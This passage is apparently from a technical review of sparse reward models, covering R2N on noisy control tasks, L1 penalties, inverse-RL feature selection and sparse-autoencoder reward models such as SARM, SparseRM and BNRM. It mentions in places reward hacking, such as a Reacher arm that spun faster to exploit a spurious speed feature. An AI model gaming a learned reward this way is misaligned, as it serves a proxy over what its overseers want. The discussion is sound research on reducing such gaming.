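The tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated bodies. To each one, Muslimani and colleagues added inputs drawn independently from a standard normal distribution:

| Task | State inputs, including noise | Share of noise | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole-swingup | 51 | 90% | 400 |
| Walker-walk | 241 | 90% | 4,000 |
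| Cheetah-run | 171 | 90% | 1,000 |
| Quadruped-walk | 260 | 70% | 4,000 |
| Humanoid-stand | 224 | 70% | 10,000 |

The tests compared R2N with four other sparse methods. Two of them, SET and a static version, made both the reward model and the policy's networks sparse, as R2N does. SET regrows connections at random, while the static version keeps its initial random connections throughout. The other two methods changed only the reward model. One applied an L1 penalty to its weights, and the other, DropConnect, set a random selection of its weights to zero on each pass through the network.

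The next table gives the average true reward per episode at the end of training. The figures without sparsity are averages over 14 runs, and the others are averages over five. The last column is R2N's area under the learning curve divided by the L1 version's. This area measures learning efficiency because it is larger when a policy improves early.

| Task | No sparsity | L1 | Static | R2N | Area, R2N ÷ L1 |
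|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole-swingup | 660 | 690 | 738 | 730 | 1.06 |
| Walker-walk | 341 | 340 | 368 | 435 | 1.36 |
| Cheetah-run | 238 | 240 | 377 | 385 | 1.68 |
| Quadruped-walk | 185 | 218 | 284 | 356 | 1.43 |
| Humanoid-stand | 6 | 8 | 81 | 155 | 8.74 |

R2N learned significantly more efficiently than the L1 version in every task except Cartpole-swingup. Its final reward was higher in all five tasks, but the difference was significant only in Cheetah-run and Humanoid-stand. With five runs per method, the test could easily miss a real difference in the other three.

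The L1 penalty barely improved on no sparsity, perhaps partly because of how Muslimani and colleagues applied it. They appear to have used a penalty strength of λ = 0.01 in every task, although the number of comparisons ranged from 400 to 10,000. In Yao and colleagues' theory, λ scales as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, so it should be five times smaller for 10,000 comparisons than for 400. The penalty also acted on individual weights, so it did not favour dropping whole inputs. A grouped penalty with a tuned λ might have done better.

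Much of R2N's benefit seems to come from simply having fewer connections, although moving them towards the relevant features does help in some tasks. The static version cannot move its connections, yet its final reward was significantly below R2N's only in Humanoid-stand. Its learning efficiency was significantly lower in Humanoid-stand and Cheetah-run.

Sparsity also has a cost when there is nothing to filter out. With 1,000 comparisons in Cheetah-run, the final rewards were:

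| Share of noise | No sparsity | R2N |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 765 | 710 |
| 20% | 737 | 757 |
| 50% | 678 | 737 |
| 70% | 474 | 598 |
| 90% | 238 | 385 |
| 95% | 109 | 280 |

Muslimani and colleagues tested only whether R2N was better. Without noise, the same test run in the other direction would find it significantly worse.

### Sparse reward or sparse policy?

R2N also prunes and regrows the input connections of the actor, the network that picks actions, and of the critics, which estimate how much reward those actions will eventually bring. To separate the effects, Muslimani and colleagues applied R2N to one part at a time in Cheetah-run. Their results fit in one table with those for the L1 penalty and for no sparsity, all averaged over five runs:

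| What is sparse | Area under the learning curve | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26,507 | 238 |
| Reward model, with L1 | 26,874 | 240 |
| Reward model, with R2N | 28,643 | 265 |
| Actor and critics, with R2N | 33,159 | 327 |
| All of them, with R2N | 45,056 | 385 |

The fair comparison is between the two versions that change only the reward model, R2N and L1. R2N's area is about 1,800 larger than L1's, but the standard errors are about 2,700 and 1,600, so this experiment gives no good reason to prefer either. Neither version clearly does better than using no sparsity.

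A sparse reward model helped when the actor and critics were sparse too. Adding it raised the final reward from 327 to 385 and the area by more than a third, and both gains were significant. In Walker-walk, full R2N also outperformed both partial versions. Perhaps a policy that itself responds to noise cannot benefit from a better reward. No experiment combined an L1 reward model with a sparse actor and critics, so it is unknown whether the L1 penalty would also help in that setting.

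The results for different comparison budgets also suggest that the reward model was not the main bottleneck. In Cheetah-run with 90% noise, the dense version's final reward rose only from 176 to 277 as the budget grew from 100 to 10,000 comparisons, while R2N reached 373 with 100. In theory, a reward model needs less protection from noise features as comparisons accumulate, but the actor and critics receive the same noisy inputs regardless of the number of comparisons.

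Muslimani and colleagues also trained policies directly on the true reward, with the same noise. R2N did about as well as these policies in three of the five tasks, so having to learn the reward hardly reduced its performance there.

### Why these tests say little about spurious features

The added inputs are noise features in the strict sense, and no action can change them. If a reward model puts weight on one, the policy receives random bonuses and penalties, which slow its learning. But the policy cannot get more reward by raising the input, unlike the arm in Tien and colleagues' Reacher task, which did so by increasing its joint speed.

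In a further experiment, Muslimani and colleagues made the noise harder to detect. They trained a policy without noise, recorded how often each real input took each value, and drew the noise features from these distributions. A fake speed reading, for example, took each value about as often as the real one. But each fake reading was a separate random draw, so it did not rise when the real speed rose, and it did not share the real speed's correlation with the reward.

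Even this made the task much harder. In Cheetah-run with 90% noise and 4,000 comparisons, R2N's final reward fell from 434 with ordinary noise to 220 with imitated noise, and the dense version's fell from 263 to 94. R2N still outscored the dense version in that test, but in Walker-walk it did no better with either 4,000 or 10,000 comparisons.

A test of spurious features would need an input that correlates with the true reward in the clips but that the policy can change independently of that reward. PEBBLE would complicate such a test because it collects comparisons during training. If the policy starts to exploit a spurious feature, the simulated rater can rank that behaviour lower in the next round, so an improvement might come from the new comparisons rather than from sparsity. Freezing the reward model before training the policy, as Tien and colleagues did, would separate the two effects.

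### L1 penalties in value networks

No published experiment appears to have penalised the hidden activations of a reward network and then optimised a policy for the reward it learned. The nearest evidence, mostly from 2019, concerns value networks, which estimate the total future reward an action will lead to.

Liu, Kumaraswamy and colleagues (2019), in *The Utility of Sparse Representations for Control in Reinforcement Learning*, tested L1 penalties on weights and on activations in four simple tasks: Mountain Car, Puddle World, Acrobot and Catcher. They first trained a network with hidden layers of 32 and 256 units on data from a fixed policy, then froze the hidden layers and let the agent learn only the last layer's weights. The agent's success therefore depended on whether the frozen units were useful.

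Both L1 penalties helped early in training in Mountain Car, but neither worked well in the other tasks. The weight penalty did not make the activations sparse. In Puddle World, two different states shared an average of 142.5 active units under this penalty, compared with 54.0 with no penalty. The activation penalty produced sparsity in Catcher, where only 2% to 3% of the units were active at a time, but Liu and colleagues suspect that this was too few.

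Their own penalty worked in all four tasks. It looks at a unit's average activation m and charges nothing as long as m is at or below a target β. Above the target, the charge is

log(m/β) + β/m − 1

With β = 0.1, a unit with an average activation of 0.2 receives a penalty of about 0.19, and one with an average of 1 receives about 1.40. L1 keeps pushing every active unit towards zero, but this penalty stops once the unit's average activation is low enough. In Puddle World, this penalty reduced the average overlap to 8.8 units. The rescaling loophole remains open in principle, but the layers did become sparse in these experiments.

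Hernandez-Garcia and Sutton trained all the layers together while the agent learned. In their version of Mountain Car, the agent loses a point on every step except when it reaches the goal, so its total score over 200,000 steps depends on how often it got there. It reached the goal about 1,115 times with no penalty, 1,128 times with L1 on activations and 1,406 times with L1 on weights. In Catcher, both L1 penalties lowered the score. A squared penalty on activations improved the results in both games, which suggests that the benefit did not come from exact zeros.

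In a more recent experiment, Davelouis, Martin and Bowling (2025) used L1 to choose connections and then removed the penalty. In *On the Interplay Between Sparsity and Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they trained a dense value network with an L1 penalty on simplified versions of the video games Breakout and Space Invaders. They deleted every hidden-layer weight that was smaller than average, about 91% of them, and trained a new network with only the remaining connections. It performed about as well as a dense network and better than one with the same number of random connections. The connections chosen by L1 helped only when the hidden weights were trained too. When the hidden weights were left at random values and only the output layer was trained, these connections did worse than random ones in Breakout and no better in Space Invaders.

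These results transfer poorly to reward models. A value network learns partly from its own changing estimates, and an update for one state can make its estimates for others worse. Liu and colleagues wanted sparse activations mainly to prevent this interference, which is less of a problem for a reward model because it learns from fixed labels. The experiments also added no irrelevant inputs. They are evidence about how the penalties behave in training, including their tendency to leave too few units active, but not about which features the penalties would remove from a reward.

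### Selecting features from expert behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. Some methods select a few features before they learn any weights, which makes the reward sparse without a penalty.

*Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024) starts with every state variable, its square, and the product of every pair of different variables as candidate features. CartPole, in which a cart has to balance a pole, has four state variables, so there are 4 + 4 + 6 = 14 candidates. The method assumes that the logarithm of a recording's probability equals its total reward minus a constant, which means the expert is more likely to behave in ways that earn more reward. It estimates the probability from how common the recorded states are in the expert's data, then tests how well each candidate alone predicts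 the logarithm.

The score for each candidate is an F-statistic. For a single feature and N recordings, it equals

F = (N − 2) × r² / (1 − r²)

where r is the feature's correlation with the log probability. F rises whenever r² rises, so this rule ranks features by the strength of their correlation and nothing else. An irrelevant habit of the expert, such as moving fast whenever it does well, can rank as high as the goal itself. Two features that carry the same information can also both be selected, because the rule never considers them together.

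These are the average true rewards of the resulting policies, where higher (or less negative) is better:

| Task | State variables only | All candidates | Selected candidates | Policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −468 | −221 | −217 | −157 |
| CartPole | 8 | 115 | 455 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −500 | −132 | −135 | −74 |

Selection made a large difference only in CartPole, where using every candidate failed. Baimukashev and colleagues suggest that noise or spurious correlations among the candidates may have caused the failure. In the other two tasks, using every candidate worked as well as selection.

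Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection*, extended the method to products of three variables and to four simulated robots. The selection rule is still based on correlation, although they add some poor behaviour to the data and label it as improbable. The final rewards have between 10 and 20 weights, compared with 609 in the neural networks of two competing methods. The table includes AIRL, the stronger of the two in three of the four tasks:

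| Task | Weights | State variables only | AIRL | Selected features | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 12 | 4,923 | 5,264 | 5,514 | 6,806 |
| Walker2d | 16 | 1,157 | 1,856 | 3,108 | 4,242 |
| Hopper | 10 | 1,222 | 1,289 | 2,110 | 2,901 |
| Ant | 20 | 1,681 | −1,189 | 2,236 | 1,970 |

The selected features gave the best learned reward in every task. In Ant, the policy scored above the expert, but scores varied between runs by far more than that margin. These comparisons show that a reward with very few weights can be good enough to train a policy, but they do not isolate the effect of selection, because the alternatives in the table differ in more than the number of features.

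A reward this small is easy to inspect. In HalfCheetah, the largest weight, 1.59, is on forward speed, which the true reward also favours. Over 150 recordings, the total learned reward had a correlation of 0.78 with the true one. But the learned reward also contains the term 1.03 × s₁₀² × s₅, a product of two other state variables. The true reward depends only on forward progress and a penalty for large torques. The state variables do not include the torques, so this term could be a useful stand-in for them or it could be spurious, and the correlation test does not distinguish between these possibilities.

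The way these methods learn the weights gives some protection that a fixed set of comparisons lacks. After selecting the features, they repeatedly train a policy on the current reward and change each weight in proportion to

expert's average for the feature − policy's average for the feature

Suppose speed is spurious but has a positive weight, and the policy starts to spin faster than the expert ever moved. The expert's speed minus the policy's is then negative, so the weight on speed falls. This corrects the excess even if nobody knows that speed is irrelevant, but it can only make the policy match the expert in the training environment. If the expert always moves fast there, the learned reward can still favour speed, which may mislead a policy trained in a new setting. Methods that learn causally invariant rewards therefore use experts recorded in several settings.

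## Sparse layers in language reward models

In simulated control, the candidate features were state variables and their products, which a designer could list and name. A designer has no such list for a language model, because its hidden state is a few thousand numbers for each word fragment, and a property such as politeness usually shows up as a pattern across many of them. Yao and colleagues put an L1 penalty on the head weights, which brought small gains in accuracy but could only select among the individual numbers. Other designs first convert the hidden state, usually with a sparse autoencoder, into a longer list of features that people can interpret more easily.

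### Training a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds a model's hidden state from a few units of a large dictionary. Its encoder is a layer of ReLU units, called latents, which turn the hidden state x into activations zᵢ of zero or more. Each latent also has a direction dᵢ, a list of numbers as long as the hidden state. The decoder adds up these directions in proportion to the activations, plus a constant c:

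rebuilt x = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Training minimises

loss = |x − rebuilt x|² + λ × Σ zᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the L1 activation penalty described earlier. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) lists alternatives to this penalty, including the top-k rule, also described earlier, and JumpReLU, which outputs zero below a threshold learned for each latent.

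The SAE's loss contains no preference labels, whereas a penalty on the reward model itself competes directly with the fit to the labels. An SAE trained on general text therefore cannot learn the accidental correlations of a preference dataset, but nothing in its training favours the properties that raters care about. Suppose a property adds a direction of length 1 to the hidden state. If half of all texts have the property, leaving it out of the dictionary adds 0.25 to the average squared error, even with the best constant c. If one text in a thousand has it, the increase is only 0.001. A rare property that matters a great deal, such as dangerous advice, may therefore get no latent, while common properties of style get many. The reward model is limited to the latents in the dictionary, and it can still use the spurious ones.

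### SARM, a linear reward on SAE latents

In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) present a design called SARM. They first trained a top-k SAE on about a billion tokens of web text, using Llama 3 models with three and eight billion parameters. They took the hidden state from halfway up the network, and only at the last token of each sentence, so that latents would capture the meaning of the sentence rather than of a single word. The SAE has 16 times as many latents as the hidden state has dimensions, which gives 65,536 latents for the larger model, with 192 active at a time.

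They then discarded the upper half of the language model, attached the encoder to the lower half and added a linear head:

score = Σ wᵢzᵢ

Zhang and colleagues trained the head and the lower half on 80,000 comparisons with the usual cross-entropy loss, keeping the encoder frozen. Each score passes through 192 latents, but the reward as a whole can draw on all 65,536 because the loss has no penalty on the head weights wᵢ. Training the lower half also changes the encoder's input, so a latent can come to respond to something new, because the reconstruction error no longer ties it to its old meaning. Zhang and colleagues interpreted the latents after this step, which avoided outdated labels.

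On RewardBench 2, a standard accuracy test for reward models, the results were:

| Reward model | Score |
|---|---|
| SARM, from the 8-billion-parameter model | 73.6 |
| Same, with an SAE trained on every word fragment | 71.5 |
| Same, with a randomly initialised encoder | 68.4 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B, an ordinary reward model with nearly twice the parameters | 71.8 |

The trained dictionary clearly beats a random layer of the same size. But the table doesn't include a dense head on the same half of the network, which would be the natural comparison for judging the effect of sparsity. Zhang and colleagues also varied k, the number of active latents, on the smaller model, and the score rose only from 62.0 at k = 48 to 62.9 at k = 240. The accuracy seems to come from what the dictionary learned and hardly at all from how few latents are active.

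Besides measuring accuracy, the researchers tested whether they could edit the reward. Multiplying the head weight of one safety-related latent raised the scores of safe answers to safety prompts and left other scores almost unchanged. They did not measure length bias or train a policy on the reward.

The SARM examples give some reason to expect bias. GPT-4o labelled each latent from texts that activate it. It labelled one latent with a large positive weight "ethical considerations", but one of the three sample texts for that latent is a stock closing line that invites the user to "feel free to ask". A second positively weighted latent, labelled as guidance and support, also responds to such closing lines. If raters do not care about these lines, SARM is rewarding a spurious feature, and the labels obscure this.

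### SparseRM, directions chosen by how often latents fire

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SparseRM*, use published SAEs and leave the language model untouched. For each latent, they compute

separation = share of preferred answers that activate it − share of rejected answers that activate it

They keep the 128 latents with the highest separation and the 128 with the lowest, then use only the decoder directions of these latents, not their activations. The hidden state's inner products with these directions give 256 numbers, which a small network with about 130,000 weights turns into a score. The sparse dictionary therefore helps select the directions, but the numbers used to compute the reward are dense.

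This selection rule resembles the way an L1 penalty picks its first feature. In a linear reward model with all weights at zero, the pull on a yes-or-no feature's weight is half the feature's separation, so the latent with the largest separation in either direction enters first as λ falls. L1 then recalculates the pulls, but SparseRM never does. In the earlier example, where length correlated at 0.6 with both worked examples and references, length has the strongest initial pull of the three, so this kind of rule would rank it first.

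Liu and colleagues trained on roughly 1,000 comparisons for each of three tasks: truthfulness (TruthfulQA), general safety (SafeRLHF) and resistance to hostile prompts (Red-Teaming). They compared several inputs for the reward head, with Gemma 2 9B as the language model. The figures are accuracy on test pairs:

| Input to the reward head | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations of the selected latents | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |
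| Inner products with random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Inner products with the selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| The whole hidden state | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

The truly sparse input, in the first row, did no better than random directions. Choosing directions with the SAE improved results by 1.4 to 2.9 points over random ones, but the model still performed only as well as one with a head that takes the entire hidden state as input.

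They also used SparseRM while training policies. In each of five rounds, the policy wrote a correct and an incorrect answer to every question, SparseRM discarded the pairs that it ranked the wrong way round, and the policy trained on the rest with DPO. These are the accuracies of the resulting policies:

| Filter | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | 58.9% | 62.0% |
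| Ordinary reward model | 78.7% | 59.3% | 62.5% |
| Reward on the whole hidden state | 78.7% | 59.5% | 64.9% |
| SparseRM | 79.9% | 60.4% | 65.2% |

Liu and colleagues argue that the selected directions are more robust to the shift from training data to the policy's own answers. They found that the training answers and the policy's answers look more alike in those directions than in the whole hidden state. The advantage over the whole hidden state is consistent but small. With 1,000 test pairs for each safety task, the standard error of each accuracy is 1.3 to 1.5 points, which is larger than any of the gaps between the last two rows.

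This is also a mild form of optimisation, because the reward model only filters out pairs and the policy never searches for the answers that the reward model scores highest. The Reacher arm learned to spin through that kind of search. The experiments measure accuracy and the effect of filtering, but not reliance on length or format.

### Sparse factors learned together with the reward

The Bayesian non-negative reward model (BNRM) needs no separate dictionary. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, replace the linear head with 1,024 factors that the model learns from the comparisons:

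score = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θ₁₀₂₄Φ₁₀₂₄

Here θ measures how strongly each factor is present in one answer, and Φ is the factor's weight across the whole dataset. Neither can be negative. Both are random during training. The network outputs a distribution for each value and draws from it, which is meant to stop the model from becoming overconfident. The loss is

cross-entropy + η × (divergence of θ from its prior + divergence of Φ from its prior)

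where the divergence is the KL divergence and η is 0.00001. Duan and colleagues want sparsity in θ to separate the properties of each answer, and sparsity in Φ to remove biases that run through the dataset.

It is doubtful that the priors produce this sparsity. Both are exponential distributions with an average of 1. In the simplest case, where the learned distribution is also exponential and has average m, its divergence from the prior is

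m − 1 − log m

The first term is an L1 penalty, but the last one grows without limit as m approaches zero. The total is 0 at m = 1, 0.31 at m = 2 and 1.40 at m = 0.1, so the terms together pull factors towards 1. The zeros come from a ReLU that sets the scale of each distribution. The strength η also matters little. When Duan and colleagues made it ten times smaller, the model scored 72.7% on RewardBench, an earlier version of the test above, compared with 72.5% in the main experiment. No experiment separates the effect of sparsity from those of non-negativity, random draws or the learning rate, which was five to ten times higher for BNRM than for the baselines.

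The gains in accuracy are still large. With Gemma 2B as the language model and 40,000 comparisons from the Unified-Feedback dataset, BNRM raised accuracy from 68.8% to 74.2% on held-out pairs and from 64.5% to 72.5% on RewardBench. Its advantage grew as data became scarcer. On RewardBench, BNRM trained on 1,000 comparisons matched an ordinary reward model trained on 20,000. It was also more robust to randomly flipped labels. In theory, a method that filters out noise features should have such benefits.

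Unlike SARM and SparseRM, BNRM has had a direct test for bias. RM-Bench contains versions of the same comparisons in different styles. In its Hard subset, the worse answer is longer and better formatted, while in its Easy subset style favours the better answer. On the Hard subset, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.488 for the ordinary reward model to 0.123 for BNRM. Accuracy tells a less encouraging story:

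| RM-Bench subset | Ordinary reward model | BNRM |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 76.4% | 82.9% |
| Normal | 61.7% | 62.1% |
| Hard | 33.6% | 36.3% |

BNRM still preferred the worse answer in nearly two-thirds of the Hard pairs. The gap between Easy and Hard, which roughly measures how much style affects the score, widened from 42.8 to 46.6 points. These accuracy results are compatible with the correlation because the correlation is calculated across answers to many different prompts, while accuracy compares answers to the same prompt. A model can also stop relying on length but still rely on formatting.

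Duan and colleagues had GPT-5 describe three of the twenty factors with the largest weights. One responds to formatting, specifically step-by-step writing with lists and subheadings, and another to very short answers. The third responds to low-quality replies, including a refusal to explain how to blow up a balloon. Because no weight can be negative, this third factor cannot lower a reply's score, and any weight above zero rewards low-quality replies.

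Duan and colleagues also tested BNRM under optimisation. They generated up to 405 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, selected the answer that each reward model scored highest, and used a larger reward model to score the selected answers. With Gemma 2 2B, the ordinary model gave its selected answers higher scores than the other models gave theirs, but the larger model scored those answers lowest and BNRM's highest. The larger model was itself trained on Unified-Feedback, so it may share some of the biases in question.

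Reinforcement learning gave mixed results. Duan and colleagues used a BNRM version of a strong existing reward model to train two eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 policies. They report average gains of 12.15 and 6.57 points over eight benchmarks, but averaging the individual scores in the same table gives gains of only 7.5 and 0.2. About two-thirds of the 7.5-point gain comes from a trivia test, on which accuracy rose from 32.6% to 72.0%. Preference training is unlikely to teach a model that many facts, so the policy may have learned to answer in the expected format instead. On the second policy, four of the five competing reward models had a higher average than BNRM.

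Two experts also compared answers from the first trained policy with those of the model it started from. On average they preferred the trained policy in 51% of 50 pairs and the original in 31%. This shows that training helped, but training with an ordinary reward model might have helped as much.

### Limiting information instead of features

A reward model can also restrict how much information about an answer reaches the score. *InfoRM* (2024) introduced this idea, the information bottleneck, to reward modelling. Its encoder turns each answer into a short code of random numbers. For every number it outputs an average μ and a standard deviation σ, and the model draws the number from the normal distribution they define. The head sees only the code. The loss is

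cross-entropy + β × Σ ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²)

The sum runs over the numbers in the codes of both answers, and each term is the KL divergence from a standard normal distribution. A number with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every answer adds zero to the sum, but it is pure noise and gives the head no information. If μ is 1 for some answers and −1 for others, with σ = 0.5, the head can usually tell them apart, and the number adds 0.82 to the sum for each answer. Raising β turns the numbers that contribute least to predicting the labels into pure noise.

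This bottleneck removes noise features for the same reason that an L1 penalty does. It doesn't protect against a spurious feature that predicts the labels, and one number in the code can combine several features. In Duan and colleagues' comparison, InfoRM scored higher than the ordinary reward model on RewardBench, with 71.2% against 64.5% for Gemma 2B and 79.2% against 75.7% for Gemma 2 2B. In their reinforcement learning experiment, both policies trained with InfoRM finished with average benchmark scores within 0.2 points of their starting averages.

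Liu and Shukla examined which features pass through such a bottleneck in *Compression at a Cost*. They trained reward models on safety-oriented comparisons with different values of β, then trained one SAE on the hidden states just before the bottleneck and another on those just after it. Spurious features fell by 100%, but safety-relevant features also weakened. Even with the best value of β, the model's average score on RewardBench was lower than a standard reward model's.

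A complete loss of spurious features is the most favourable result for compression so far. However, it relies on the second SAE detecting any that remain, and a feature that has merged with others may no longer have its own latent. The loss of accuracy also contrasts with Duan and colleagues' results for InfoRM. The training data may explain the difference, since fitting a bottleneck to safety comparisons does not train it to preserve the information needed for other kinds of question. Liu and Shukla describe the outcome as "hyper-specialized safety auditors".

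### Preference training that leaned on style

Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, used preference training to select SAE latents and examined which ones were selected. Their system steers a policy and contains no reward model. A frozen language model produces the hidden state, and a small trainable adapter strengthens or weakens selected latents. The adapter applies the soft-threshold rule with a learned threshold for each latent, and the loss includes an L1 penalty on the resulting adjustments. The penalty strength was 0.1 for Gemma 2 2B and 0.01 for Gemma 2 9B. The rest of the loss comes from SimPO, a method similar to DPO that raises the average log probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones.

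The trained adapter adjusted an average of 95 latents at a time in the smaller model, from a dictionary of about 65,000, and 58 in the larger one, from about 16,000. Ferrao and colleagues then had a language model sort the latents by their text descriptions. "Alignment" latents concern matters such as ethics, safety and honesty, while "style" latents concern punctuation, lists and other formatting. They switched off the adapter's control of one group at a time and measured the preference loss, where lower is better:

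| Model | Before training | Full adapter | Alignment latents off | Style latents off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 6.99 | 2.58 | 2.63 | 5.12 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.09 | 2.46 | 2.67 | 3.21 |

Per latent, losing control of style did about 37 times as much damage as losing control of alignment in the smaller model and nearly 6 times as much in the larger one. The L1 penalty kept the adjustments sparse, but the features that remained were those that reduced the loss most relative to the penalty they incurred, and these mostly concerned presentation.

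The 9B model's preference loss was a poor guide to its behaviour. The loss was lower than that of a fully fine-tuned version (2.74), yet the model's win rate in a test of open-ended writing fell from 34.7% to 0.2%, and its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 75.7% to zero. Retraining with the style latents masked raised the win rate only to 5.6%.

A reward model might rely on style less than a model trained with SimPO, because it only has to rank finished answers. SimPO has to make the preferred text more probable, and adjusting punctuation and formatting is a direct way to do that. The latents were also sorted imperfectly, with moderate to good agreement with human labels, though Ferrao and colleagues found that the result held under pessimistic assumptions about the sorting errors.

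### Latents that merge correlated features

Methods that select latents assume that each latent represents one feature. Chanin and colleagues show that an SAE with too few latents instead mixes features that tend to occur together, which they call feature hedging. This happens because SAEs are trained to minimise reconstruction error, and reconstructing two features roughly can give a lower error than reconstructing one exactly.

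Suppose that 30% of answers cite an invented source, 10% cite a real one and the rest cite none. Citing any source adds a direction f₁ to the hidden state, and a real source adds a second direction f₂. Both have length 1 and are perpendicular. The SAE has a single latent for the two, with the same direction in its encoder and decoder and no constants. These are the probabilities from one of Chanin and colleagues' own examples, and the errors follow from them:

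| Direction of the latent | Error for an invented source | Error for a real source | Average error over all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ alone | 0 | 1 | 0.100 |
| 0.96 f₁ + 0.29 f₂ | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.070 |

Training therefore favours the mixture. The latent's activation is 0.96 for an invented source and 1.25 for a real one. With any nonzero weight on this latent, the reward head gives an invented source 77% of the credit it gives a real one, even if the raters care only about real ones.

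A stronger L1 penalty does not help when the second feature never occurs without the first, because mixing it into the latent does not make the latent fire more often. Chanin and colleagues found the same for negatively correlated features. The penalty did remove the mixing when two features were weakly positively correlated and each could occur alone. For more strongly correlated features, a high penalty may not be enough.

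To measure hedging in real language models, they added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training and checked whether the old latents' directions lost components of the new ones. Without hedging, the old directions should barely change. Hedging was far worse in SAEs with about 4,000 latents or fewer, but it never reached zero, even in SAEs with 65,536 latents, as many as the larger SARM has. It seemed to be worse in top-k-type SAEs than in those with an L1 penalty.

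A larger dictionary reduces hedging but worsens feature absorption, another fault, which the sparsity rule causes. For example, a latent for American cities may fail to fire on New York because a more specific latent fires instead. A reward head that relies on the general latent would miss those cases. Hedging also limits methods that suppress chosen latents, because part of an unwanted feature may remain in other latents.

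### Telling good answers from finished ones

Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, tried to get an SAE to learn features of good reasoning by choosing its training data. They took 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward attempts at problems, already scored in a reinforcement learning run, and trained a JumpReLU SAE on the hidden states. They then kept only the latents that individually distinguished the two groups. The groups formed clean clusters in those latents, with a silhouette score of 0.79 (1 means perfect separation and 0 means none), compared with 0.005 over all 16,384 latents.

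Much of the separation reflected whether the attempt was finished. Among high-reward attempts, 99% had a final answer in a box, compared with 69% of the others, and 100% had closed their reasoning block, compared with 83%. A classifier given only those two facts and the attempt's length reached an AUC of 0.70. (AUC is the probability that a random high-reward attempt scores above a random attempt from the others, so guessing gives 0.5.) A classifier based on words and phrases reached 0.75 on held-out text without using the model's internals.

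Completeness is partly a legitimate signal, since people want a finished answer, but a policy can put a wrong answer in a box. Nagilla and colleagues also applied a general SAE trained without the reward, and it did not separate the groups (silhouette score 0.01). They conclude that their own SAE had fitted the selected data. However, all their results come from single runs, and a trained classifier might still find the difference despite a low silhouette score over thousands of latents. SparseRM, for instance, reached high accuracy with directions from general SAEs, although its selection rule is open to the same confound because it keeps the latents that fire more often on one side.

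There is better evidence that a small part of a hidden state can hold the information needed to compute a score. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained a small network to predict from a language model's hidden state whether the model would answer a problem correctly. When they deleted the inputs with the smallest weights, the predictions stayed about as accurate with fewer than 1% of the inputs left, in several models and on tasks including mathematics, coding and following instructions.

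Xu and colleagues also set the most important 1% of numbers to zero in one layer of a seven-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on a mathematics benchmark fell from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer, while zeroing a random 1% hardly changed it. Recall of facts, which they tested in one layer, changed by less than four points. They call this evidence preliminary. The chosen numbers may have unusually large values, in which case removing them would be harmful for other reasons.

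The result supports the premise that a few numbers can be enough to predict whether an answer will be correct, though human preference may be harder to compress. Those few numbers can still depend on many features. Xu and colleagues point out that the best prediction of a right-or-wrong outcome is a single number, so in principle one neuron could hold it. That number would combine everything that predicts success, including any spurious features.

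In their main test, they made the predictions before the model had written any of its answer. This rules out the shortcut of judging how complete the answer looks, but the predictions could still depend on how hard the question looks. At the end of the answer, the AUC was mostly above 0.8, but a boxed result could have contributed to this.

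## Adding information about which features matter

If speed and closeness rise and fall together in every training comparison, an L1 penalty cannot identify which one the rater cares about, so the designer has to supply that information. The designer can name the features that should not count, collect comparisons in which those features vary separately, or record where each example came from so that training can discount correlations that hold in only some sources.

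### Naming the unwanted feature

With an L1 penalty, even a slight hint about which feature is unwanted can be enough to remove it. In the earlier two-weight model, any weights on closeness and speed that add up to 1.5 fit the comparisons equally well. Suppose the designer suspects speed and penalises its weight at twice the rate for closeness. The penalty is then 1.5λ if all the weight is on closeness and 3λ if it is all on speed, so the L1 penalty removes speed completely. It would do the same if the rate for speed were only 1% higher than the rate for closeness. A squared penalty with the doubled rate leaves a weight of 0.5 on speed. But if the designer suspects the wrong feature, the L1 penalty completely removes the relevant one instead.

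This works only for features that have their own input or unit. In a language model, the designer first has to find the feature. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) do so for Markdown, the markup that produces headings, bold text and lists, in *SteerRM*. They had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 Markdown answers, spread evenly over chat, reasoning, mathematics and code, and then strip out the markup without changing the wording. Any difference in how a reward model processes the two versions of an answer is therefore due to format.

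Sun and colleagues ran both versions through an existing reward model and used published sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to convert its hidden states into latents. For each latent, they averaged the activation over the answer and subtracted the plain version's average from the Markdown version's. They then ranked the latents by

score = average difference / (spread of the differences + ε)

where both quantities are first rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A latent ranks high if formatting activates it both strongly and consistently. They kept the top ten from the first ten layers of the network. In later layers, the SAEs could no longer rebuild the hidden states well, because they had been trained on the base language model and not on the reward model.

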